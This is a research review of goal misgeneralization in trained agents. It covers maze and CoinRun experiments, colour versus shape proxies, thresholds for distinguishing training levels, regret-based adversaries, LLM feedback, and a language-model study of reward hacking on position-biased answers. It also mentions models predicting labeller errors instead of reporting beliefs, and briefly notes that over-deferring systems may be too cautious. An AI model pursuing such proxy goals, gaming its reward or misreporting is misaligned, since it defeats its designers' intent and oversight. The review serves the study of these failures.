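The network's goal is harder to name. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals and that the layout of the maze determines which one it pursues. One could also describe it as having a single goal that includes both the cheese and the corner, with less weight on whatever is farther away. Both descriptions fit the finding that distances predict its choices. A researcher who watched it in only a few mazes could conclude that it had learned either the intended goal or the proxy, depending on where the cheese was.

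## Which proxy does an agent learn when several fit its training equally well?

The corner-maze agent could have learned to find the cheese or to go to the top right, since both earned the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn whichever goal is easier. They suggested that a proxy may be easier than the intended goal because its features are simpler or better suit the inductive biases of the network and its training method. A proxy may also be *denser*, meaning that the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent guidance. They did not test these ideas separately, and they left it to future work to determine which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

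Density is the least promising general explanation. It may have contributed to the key-collecting agent's behaviour, but in the corner maze the mouse reached the cheese and the corner at the same moment, so neither goal was denser than the other. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. But those agents received reward for the proxy itself, while an agent that misgeneralizes learns the proxy without being rewarded for it.

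### What counts as simple for a network

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, argues informally that training favors simpler rules. Its example is a network with only three adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. If a rule works whenever one parameter has the right value, the working settings form a surface in three-dimensional space. If two parameters must be right, they form only a line. Training starts at a random point and stops near a working setting, so it is more likely to end on the surface. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how much space each solution occupies.

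The argument requires a measure of simplicity other than length in English, because "reach the coin" is at least as short as "reach the right-hand end". Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured simplicity for image classifiers in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They trained networks on pictures in which an object's colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the correct label perfectly, then tested them on pictures where these features disagreed. Three types of network, each trained from ten random starting points, relied on colour far more than on any other feature. The researchers also estimated how many parameters a network needed to learn each feature on its own: about 1,200 for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation.

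The post proposed disturbing a trained network, retraining it and seeing which solution it reached. Scimeca and colleagues had already tried this. Networks that used colour still did so after large disturbances and retraining, while networks that had learned another feature gradually switched to colour, as one would expect if colour-based solutions occupy more of parameter space. Resistance to disturbance didn't perfectly track simplicity, since networks that used shape withstood larger disturbances than those that used size, even though shape needed more parameters.

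A feature can also be easy to learn because it is prominent in the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how *predictive* a feature is from how *available* it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each predicted the correct label 90 per cent of the time. The larger the circle was relative to the square, the more the network relied on it. With a large enough size difference, the network relied too much on the circle even when the square was the better predictor. In the cheese-and-dish maze, the dish's extra input channels similarly made it more available.

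Both studies used classifiers, which do not act. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning and connect simplicity with the order of learning. Their theory describes an idealized learner that compares all the policies a network could represent. Roughly, it favours the policy with the lowest value of

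n × regret + λ × ln n.

Here n is the amount of experience, and *regret* is how far the policy's average return falls short of the best possible. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures complexity and is low when many nearby settings of the network perform about equally well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy of going to the corner has 0.01 more regret than a policy of going to the cheese, but its λ is lower by 10. The corner policy has the lower total until 0.01 × n exceeds 10 × ln n, at about n = 9,100. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the two policies have equal regret there, and the simpler corner policy keeps its advantage however long training lasts.

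Elliott and colleagues then trained an agent in a gridworld, with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top left region, collecting the cheese on the way if it could, and only later went directly to the cheese. At the transitions, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose. The agent passed through two position-based proxies even though its training often penalized them. The first resembles CoinRun's "move right", because the agent could follow it without locating anything. The stages came in the order the theory predicts, although this was one small environment and ordinary training differs from the theory's idealized learner.

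### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so that it could not rely on position. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent followed colour rather than shape, choosing the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

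When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to reproduce this result, they noticed that the game shrinks its image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about 20 per cent. The agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because the line was not in its input.

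They built a simpler version with mazes of 5 by 5 squares, no dead ends, pure colours and objects that stayed visible. This cut a training run from 40 hours of processor time to about 40 minutes, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in seed. An agent heading for one object stepped on another by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

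Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line.

The likely explanation is how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red channel or the green one. If it uses only the green channel and the background is black, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line it was trained on, a yellow gem is visible but has the wrong shape, and a red line is invisible. The agent would then choose the yellow gem over the red line, as if it were following colour, and the green line over the yellow gem, as if it were following shape.

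To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents' choices between these lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line, so the channel explanation is good but incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

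Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents to reach a red line on a black background. These agents could find the line in only one channel, so the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

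### Goals learned one after another

The agents described so far had only one goal in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Young, studies what happens when an agent learns to pursue one object and then another. The mazes are 8 by 8 squares, and each square is 16 pixels wide, so the network's input can include even small details of a shape. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it.

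Each goal was a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which gives 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained eight copies of each agent, each with a different red or black object as a second goal. This produced 12 agents with one goal and 96 with two. They trained another 190 agents with a *distractor*, an object that gave no reward, in the maze during some of the training, for a total of 298 agents.

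They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, running 100 episodes per pair. The objects included green ones and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, that had never been goals. Training did not require agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but their choices were still fairly coherent. Excluding near ties, the object scores mentioned earlier predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of new pairs.

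Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, probably because the maze walls were also black.

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. On average, the two-stage agents kept strong preferences for the features of their first goal, whether or not their two goals shared a feature.

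When the goals did share a feature, the agent learned less about what was new in the second goal. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It had already learned to pursue red objects, so it could reach the red cross without learning much about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light.

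### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young turned these findings into a method for predicting an agent's preferences, called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, then simulates how training would change them. Its only input is the list of goals and distractors from the agent's training.

The method first describes each object by its colour and shape. In the simplest version, each feature has a value, and an object's value, v, is the sum of its two feature values. Reaching nothing has value 0. The predicted probability of reaching the goal when it is the only object in the maze is

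P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

The method then simulates training by repeatedly changing the hidden numbers in the direction that increases

P + τ × h(P),

where h(P) is largest when P is one half. The second term prevents the agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ controls how strong this effect is. Without a distractor, the simulated training settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The method divides the increase between the goal's two features in proportion to their *strengths*, which are fixed numbers that describe how readily the network learns each feature. The next stage starts from the values that the previous one left behind.

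Suppose 1/τ is 1.5 and all values start at 0. Let the strengths be 6 for cross, 3 for red and 2 for diamond, roughly in line with Brown and Young's estimates. Training on a red diamond raises its value from 0 to 1.5. Red and diamond share the increase in the ratio 3 to 2, so red gets 0.9 and diamond gets 0.6.

The second goal is a red cross. Its value is already 0.9 because it is red, so it needs only another 0.6. Red and cross share this in the ratio 3 to 6, which adds 0.2 to red and 0.4 to cross. The table compares this agent with two others:

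| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Training on the red diamond first reduces the final value of cross from 1.0 to 0.4. Diamond stays at 0.6 during the second stage because nothing in that stage changes it. Reversing the order restores the value of cross to 1.0. If the goals shared no feature, order would make no difference in this simplified version. Brown and Young observed the same pattern in their agents, where order had strong effects only when the goals shared a feature.

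The method assigns each option a probability in proportion to e raised to the option's value. Suppose the agents in the first two rows meet a blue cross and a red ring, and blue and ring have value 0. For the agent trained only on the red cross, the blue cross has value 1.0, the red ring 0.5 and reaching neither 0, which gives probabilities of about 51, 31 and 19 per cent. For the agent trained on the red diamond first, the blue cross has value 0.4 and the red ring 1.1, which gives about 27, 55 and 18 per cent. Although both agents had the same final goal, the first should most often follow shape and the second colour.

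In the full method, training on one feature can also change the value of another. A table of numbers called the *saliency matrix* determines both these effects and the strengths. In the fitted version, training on a cross lowers the value of a ring, and training on a diamond raises the value of a circle. Distractors enter the simulation as competing options, so training can lower the value of their features.

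The saliency matrix, τ and the starting value together contain 57 adjustable numbers, which all the agents share. Brown and Young chose them by simulating the training of many agents and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error between the predicted choices and the real ones.

### Accuracy and limits

Brown and Young measured error by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, with 0 being perfect. Their method, latent policy gradients, had an error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all three outcomes were equally likely. Fitting feature values directly to each agent's observed choices gave 0.125, the lowest error possible for any method that only adds feature values. Latent policy gradients therefore achieved about 89 per cent of the improvement over guessing that such a method could achieve.

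The method predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 87.71 per cent of pairs. Accuracy fell to 79.03 per cent when the researchers ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object, perhaps because some of the remaining preferences rested on very few episodes. Both figures come from the same agents used to fit the method, so they may overstate its accuracy. The overstatement is probably small, because the error rose only to 0.153 on agents left out of the fitting.

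A harder test fitted the method only to agents with one training stage and used it to predict those with two. The error was 0.185, still about half that of guessing. This is the best evidence that the simulated training captures something real, because the method had never been fitted to an agent whose goal changed.

The order of training mattered less than the individual cases might suggest. A version that treated both goals as learned at the same time had an error of 0.153 on the full data, almost as low as the original's. A version that used only the last stage did much worse, at 0.204. For most of these agents, knowing which goals they had trained on was more useful than knowing the order.

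A model that adds feature values can't represent an agent that values red crosses but neither red objects nor crosses in general. Brown and Young tried a version that included combinations of features, and it had a higher error (0.161) than the additive model. But to limit the number of parameters, they had also removed the effects of training one feature on the value of another. A version that removed those effects without adding combinations had an error of 0.177, so combinations do seem to help.

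Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, in one type of maze, with one algorithm and one network design. Their averages cover many agents, but a difference between two individual agents, such as the red-cross and red-diamond agents, could be partly due to chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that this is a serious possibility.

### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

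Brown and Young say their finding agrees with earlier evidence that convolutional networks favour shape over colour. They cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which tested image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks matched new objects by shape rather than colour 68 per cent of the time in one set of images and 97 per cent in another. The size of this preference varied greatly between seeds, although the networks classified images about equally well.

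This preference may come from the photographs rather than the network. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) tested this with an agent that learned words by walking up to objects in a simulated room. One made-up word always referred to a black pencil. Given that word, the agent then had to choose between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to match by colour. Agents matched by shape only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier by default because the agent receives it directly in the pixels. They also suggest that ImageNet favours shape because many more of its categories depend on shape.

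*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), which Brown and Young also cite, is consistent with this. Its networks learned to favour shape from a few examples in which shape determined the category and colour was random. By contrast, Brown and Young's single-goal agents each saw one object whose colour and shape never varied, so both features identified the goal equally well, except when the goal was black, the same colour as the walls.

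The disagreement more likely comes from how visible the objects were. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, objects sometimes shrank to a few pixels or vanished, which left little shape to learn. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object occupied a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The features also differ too much for a general rule about colour and shape. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for cross and 6.1 for both plus and ring, but only 3.5 for diamond, below blue (4.8) and red (4.5).

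This does not account for the colour preference in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, where the shapes were visible. The background may matter. On black, a red line and a green line share no colour channel. Brown and Young's floor must have been lighter than black, or their black goals would have been invisible. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross both appeared as dark crosses in the green channel, and an agent relying on that channel would have treated them alike. Agents that detect objects the same way could then seem to prefer colour in one maze and shape in the other. Neither study tested this.

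"Agents prefer colour" and "agents prefer shape" are therefore poor guides to which proxy an agent will learn. It is more useful to examine the input exactly as the network receives it, checking how many pixels and channels each candidate feature occupies and what else looks the same in those channels. The agent's earlier training matters too, since a feature it already pursues can stop it from learning a new one. Even then, these checks can only help predict how often a preference is likely to appear across seeds, not what a particular agent will do.

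Latent policy gradients can make predictions about which proxy an agent will learn more precise, but only after researchers have trained and tested many agents in the same kind of environment. The method is also limited to the features that the researchers thought to include. In CoinRun, a version that described objects only by colour and shape could not have predicted the proxy "move right", because its features would not have included direction.

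## How often must goal and proxy come apart in training before the failure disappears?

The share of distinguishing levels, those in which following the proxy can reduce the agent's reward, needed to prevent goal misgeneralization varies between environments. In one game, 2 per cent made it much less common, while in some mazes standard training kept failing until the share reached about 10 per cent. Researchers find such figures by repeating the same training with different shares. Testing many shares shows how easily the failure can be removed, whereas a demonstration with no distinguishing levels shows only that it can happen. If a few distinguishing levels remove the failure, a designer who knows which ones to include can prevent it with little effort, but if it persists despite thousands of them, it is harder to dismiss as a quirk of the setup.

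### Early results

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that moving it in more levels reduced it further. They tested no share between 0 and 2 per cent, so a smaller one might also have worked.

Ignoring the coin would have cost these agents very little in training. The standard agent in *CoinRun* missed about 41 per cent of moved coins. If moved coins appear in 2 per cent of levels, an agent like that loses about

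0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.008

of the available reward, or less than 1 per cent. Even so small a loss seems to have been enough to change what most of the agents learned.

In their replication, Shah and colleagues varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be placed. Agents trained with coins in the last 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. The possible positions were 10 per cent of the level apart, so in training the coin was 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the way along, and it was short of the end in about two thirds of the levels.

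Widening the range of positions worked less well in the maze, where Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a region at the top right during training and varied the region's size. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

The maze result is less puzzling given that the training levels ruled out "go to the corner" but not "go to the top right area". When the region is 5 by 5 squares, the cheese is outside the corner square in most levels, so the distinguishing share for "go to the corner" is very high. But the cheese is always in the top right area, so a mouse that heads there and then picks up any cheese nearby does well in every level. A distinguishing share always refers to a particular proxy, and levels that rule out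 that proxy may not rule out a similar one.

### The sweep across three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a much wider range of proportions in their three mazes, from one distinguishing level in 100,000 to one in ten. Their standard method, *domain randomization*, draws every training level from the same fixed mixture.

| Maze | Share at which standard training stopped failing | Where the reward is in ordinary training levels | What the proxy costs in a distinguishing level |
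|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10 per cent | Always top left | The mouse gets no cheese if it stays in the corner |
| Keys and Chests | About 10 per cent | Anywhere | The mouse opens chests late |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1 per cent | Anywhere | The episode ends with no reward |

Each training batch ran 256 mazes for 128 steps, so a run of 200 million steps used about 6,100 batches, or 1.6 million mazes. If 10 per cent of those came from the generator that moves the cheese, that would be about 160,000 mazes. At 1 per cent it was about 16,000, and standard training in Cheese in the Corner still produced goal misgeneralization. An average batch at 1 per cent contained two or three such mazes and more than 250 in which going to the corner earned the full reward.

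Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test why Cheese on a Dish needed a smaller share, but the table suggests a possible reason. Ordinary levels in the dish maze already teach the mouse to reach cheese anywhere, so it only has to learn to follow the cheese rather than the dish.

The dish maze also gives a larger penalty, because touching the dish ends the episode. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse can visit the corner first and fetch the cheese afterwards. This delay carries only a small penalty, as in Keys and Chests.

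### What moves the threshold

The 1 per cent figure for Cheese on a Dish comes from the version with extra input channels for the dish. Without those channels, standard training was fairly robust even when a very small share of levels separated the goal from the proxy, so whether a given mixture of levels prevents the failure can depend on the network's input.

Training time matters too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended standard training in the dish maze to 1.5 billion steps with three seeds. At a distinguishing share of 0.1 per cent, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, which allows a proxy-seeking policy when the distinguishing share is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best score. Longer training should shrink that margin. The extra training helped less as the share got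 smaller.

The thresholds are also approximate. The shares in the sweep cover four powers of ten, and the published scores are averages over seeds and levels. When the researchers mapped where individual mice could find the cheese, the number of successful positions generally rose gradually with the share. The average score becomes high at about 10 per cent, but an individual mouse trained at that share may still fail to find the cheese in some positions.

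In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had cheese only within a square region around the corner, while the test levels had it anywhere. Standard training did badly for every size of region, even the whole maze, so making the distinguishing levels more varied did not make up for their rarity.

The CoinRun agents received images and trained repeatedly on 100,000 levels, whereas the mice received symbolic grids and new levels throughout training. Either difference could change the threshold, so these results do not show that mazes need five times as many exceptions as CoinRun. A designer with a new environment would need to run a new sweep.

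### Searching for levels with high regret

Adding exceptions by hand works only if the designer has guessed the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a form of training that doesn't require this guess. A program called an *adversary* selects the training levels, looking for those where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's average score and the best possible score.

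Take a mouse that always goes to the top left corner and stays there. Three levels show what the adversary would find:

| Level | Best possible score | The mouse's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, 20 steps away | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese sealed off by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary chooses levels with the cheese away from the corner, without being given any information about corners. The mouse then trains mostly on these levels, where going to the corner earns nothing, so training favours going to the cheese. As the mouse improves, its regret on these levels falls, and the adversary moves on to levels where the mouse still does badly. The objective is called *minimax expected regret* because it aims to minimise the agent's largest regret.

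The adversary needs to subtract the mouse's score from the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried adversaries that chose the levels where the mouse scored lowest, and these filled their collections with impossible mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, for most training mixtures, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 per cent of the collected levels, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary generated levels. The mice earned almost no reward to learn from and performed badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

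### Theorem 2

Minimax regret has stronger theoretical support than standard training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest that any policy can achieve, its average score on the intended goal at test time is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any distinguishing share in training or at test time.

If a policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and so has zero regret everywhere. The smallest achievable maximum regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels the adversary could choose, including the mixture of test levels.

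In the earlier example with ε = 0.01, standard training could produce a mouse that always went to the corner. Theorem 2 guarantees that a minimax policy in the same example scores within 0.01 of the best at test time. The researchers also proved a converse, that any policy scoring within ε of the best on every possible mixture of levels must meet the minimax condition.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The test levels must be among those the adversary can choose, and the adversary must find the ones where the agent's regret is highest. If it falls short of that maximum regret by up to η, the guaranteed margin grows to ε + η. The margin can also grow if the agent sees only part of the level, because there may then be no policy that does well on every level.

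The reward must also be correct in rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. This is a more serious weakness for minimax regret than for standard training, because an adversary that searches for high regret could keep choosing levels with a faulty reward, and the agent would then train heavily on those levels.

### Two ways to build the adversary

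Searching every possible level is impractical, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations. Both keep a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train the agent only on levels from it.

*Robust prioritized level replay*, or PLR⊥, draws new levels from the ordinary training mixture, lets the agent play them without learning, and adds those with the highest estimated regret to the collection. It can raise the share of distinguishing levels far above that in the original mixture, but only after it has sampled some by chance.

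*ACCEL* ("adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") also copies levels the agent has just trained on and makes 12 small random edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could turn one distinguishing level into many but could not make one from an ordinary level.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, which requires knowing the best possible score. The *oracle-latest* estimator calculates that score exactly with a program that solves the maze. This is possible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. The *max-latest* estimator instead uses the highest score the agent has achieved in that level. Both estimators subtract the agent's current average score from this value.

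PLR⊥ and ACCEL usually needed a much smaller share of distinguishing levels than standard training did to prevent goal misgeneralization. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimator prevented it at 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact estimator was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. PLR⊥ with the max-latest estimator was the least robust combination overall.

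A run with either method took nearly twice as long as standard training because the agent also had to play levels used only to estimate its regret. But the extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit. In the dish maze, standard training for 1.5 billion steps still did worse at low shares than most of the regret-based methods did within 200 million.

When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the standard versions had none to make more frequent. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese still prevented goal misgeneralization, with either estimator. Its edits created levels that separated the goal from the proxy, and the reward function gave the correct reward in those levels. This is consistent with the result of Friedl and colleagues that training may produce the wrong goal when it never separates the two.

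### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than standard training. Its adversary selected distinguishing levels no more often than chance.

The likely cause is that the estimator cannot recognize an opportunity that the mouse has never taken. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the best possible score is close to 3. If the mouse has never opened more than one chest there and still opens one on average, the estimate is

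1 − 1 = 0,

although the true regret is about 2. To the adversary, the level looks finished.

This is less of a problem in the cheese mazes, where a wandering mouse will sometimes reach the cheese and get the highest score so far on that level. The mouse is much less likely to open all three chests quickly by chance, especially when chests are rare. In ordinary levels, with ten chests and three keys, it gets high scores by chance more easily, so it is easier to see how much it could improve.

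ACCEL suffered more from this bias than PLR⊥ did. One plausible reason is that every edited level is new, so the agent has had little chance to set a good record in it. ACCEL with the exact estimator did well in the same maze, which suggests that the estimate caused the problem rather than the editing.

### Help from a mentor

A designer who cannot add levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy to training can try to supply the missing information afterward. Trinh and colleagues tested this in the CoinRun experiments described earlier, using the expert agent in place of a human supervisor who knows what to do.

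The agent always did better with help than alone, even when it asked very rarely. The researchers tested five ways to measure uncertainty from the agent's action probabilities, each on 1,000 levels, and found no significant difference between them. They also tried a program that detects unusual observations. It did only slightly better than the uncertainty measures when given the game screen, but clearly better when given the agent's internal features.

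However, even the best of these detectors only matched requesting expert help at random. The improvement therefore shows that an expert's actions are useful, but not that the agent can detect when the goal and the proxy diverge. Random requests probably helped because some came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

A program trained on levels with moved coins to decide when to call the expert outperformed every other approach, and even the expert playing alone, so there was room for a better method. But a designer who had those levels for training could have trained the agent on them instead.

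### Feedback on levels without a reward

A designer may also have examples of the new situation without knowing the correct reward in them. *CoinRun* describes an Aligned AI agent that explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. The company's algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level.

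A version that pursued the average of the two rewards collected 65.42 per cent of moved coins, about halfway between the standard agent and the version in which a person chose the reward. The exploration therefore helped even when no person chose the reward, but the algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the person with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. They used the Procgen maze with cheese in a region at the top right, and paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps. They described the setup to GPT-4, showed it examples of the mouse's routes, and asked how the learned behaviour might fail elsewhere. In 80 per cent of queries, its answer included the point that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

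The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and recorded 158 routes. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these routes and chose one route from each. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders because it tended to choose whichever route came second. They trained a separate network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward for the rest of the training, which returned to the original mazes.

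This improved the mouse's performance with randomly placed cheese for seven region sizes and made no difference for three. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, so even a perfect preference for cheese over the corner rewards the same behaviour as before. With larger regions, a new reward can penalize a mouse that goes to the corner and misses cheese a few squares away.

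GPT-4 helped even though it solved only 10 per cent of the mazes, and none that needed more than three moves. It correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a promising sign that a model can supervise tasks it cannot perform.

Their method still relied on distinguishing levels. The mouse did not train on mazes with cheese outside the region, but the new reward was based on its behaviour in those mazes. In practice, someone would first have to build or find such situations, and GPT-4 would have to suggest the right ones. GPT-4 listed many possible problems besides the position of the cheese, and the researchers chose which suggestion to follow.

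### When the exceptions come late

A sweep usually spreads out evenly through training the levels where the goal and proxy differ. These levels may be less effective at removing the failure if they appear after the agent has learned the proxy.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested this with small and medium-sized language models. They first trained the models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, so always choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problem. They then trained them for another 200 steps with the correct answers shuffled among the four options. The two rules now gave different answers on about three quarters of the questions, a far larger share than any threshold in the mazes.

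After the extra training, some models behaved almost like models trained on shuffled answers from the start, while others still chose A too often. The habit was also harder to remove outside mathematics. On 50 questions from other school and college subjects, two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 per cent for runs that had trained only on shuffled answers. Fifty questions is a small sample, and 200 steps may have been too few.

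The maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* also kept strong preferences for the features of their first goal after training on a second one. Neither study varied only the timing of the distinguishing examples while keeping their number fixed. A direct test would give one group of agents these examples early in training and another group the same examples late, then compare how many agents in each group still pursue the proxy.

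## Which correlations make a demonstration convincing?

A sceptic can accept every result of the CoinRun experiment and still deny that the agent made a mistake, because training didn't specify whether to fetch the coin or run to the right-hand end, and the agent did one of these when the coin was moved elsewhere. How well a demonstration withstands this objection depends mostly on the correlation between the intended goal and the proxy.

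### What the agent was never told

The objection is right about the training data. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise notes that the agent's training in CoinRun does not let it distinguish the two goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formalizes this idea with the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the actions the trained agent would take in the situations it visited during training are the best available. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. The definition sets no condition on situations outside training, so two goals in the set can require opposite behaviour there.

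Langosco and colleagues accept this about CoinRun and their mazes, where they call goal misgeneralization "unavoidable" if the training method's inductive biases do not match what the designer intended.

Shah and colleagues show how little the data may settle with a hypothetical example that needs no neural network. An assistant learns Alice's taste in flights from two of her past bookings. It assumes that she gives each flight a score, using one weight for cost, one for the number of stops and one for flying at night. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she prefers cheap, non-stop, daytime flights. The assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2, as if she liked to pay more and fly at night. These are the scores for her first booking:

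| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, at night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, at night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, by day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

In each of her two bookings, Alice chose the non-stop flight, which has the highest score in both columns. Her dislike of stops decided both choices, so they gave almost no evidence about the other two weights. When the assistant later books for her, it picks the flight she would like least.

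Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling all of Alice's weights would change the scores but none of the bookings. Langosco and colleagues explain that ambiguity is dangerous when two rewards fit all the behaviour seen so far but call for different behaviour in some new situation.

A person who saw Alice's two bookings would hardly conclude that she enjoys paying more, but they would be relying on knowledge of people and money that isn't in the bookings.

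### How far the reply succeeds

The usual reply is that every real system is in the same position. Conditions after training differ from those during training, and nobody can list all the differences in advance. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* suggests gathering more diverse data but warns that anticipating every relevant kind of diversity is difficult. Shah and colleagues point out that people have missed important correlations even in image classification, a comparatively simple task. One classifier of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Another system was more likely to diagnose pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients.

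In some cases, listing the missing situations would not help. In the code-checking example from Friedl and colleagues, the designer may know that subtly flawed code would separate the two goals, but the engineer who supplies the labels cannot label such code correctly. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that does perfectly on this feedback will predict the engineer's labels rather than report what it believes. In that case the feedback favours the proxy, so the fault is reward misspecification.

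The reply succeeds as a defence of the view that goal misgeneralization is a problem. The agent's goal is wrong in the sense that it differs from what the designer wanted, much as a program with a bug does the wrong thing while following its code exactly. The harm is the same whether or not the agent reasoned badly.

The objection also assumes that the agent had to pick one goal. Shah and colleagues discuss systems that track all the solutions that fit the training data and defer to a person when these lead to different actions. A coin-game agent of that kind would have stopped for human input. But a system that acts only when every solution leads to the same action may be too cautious to be useful.

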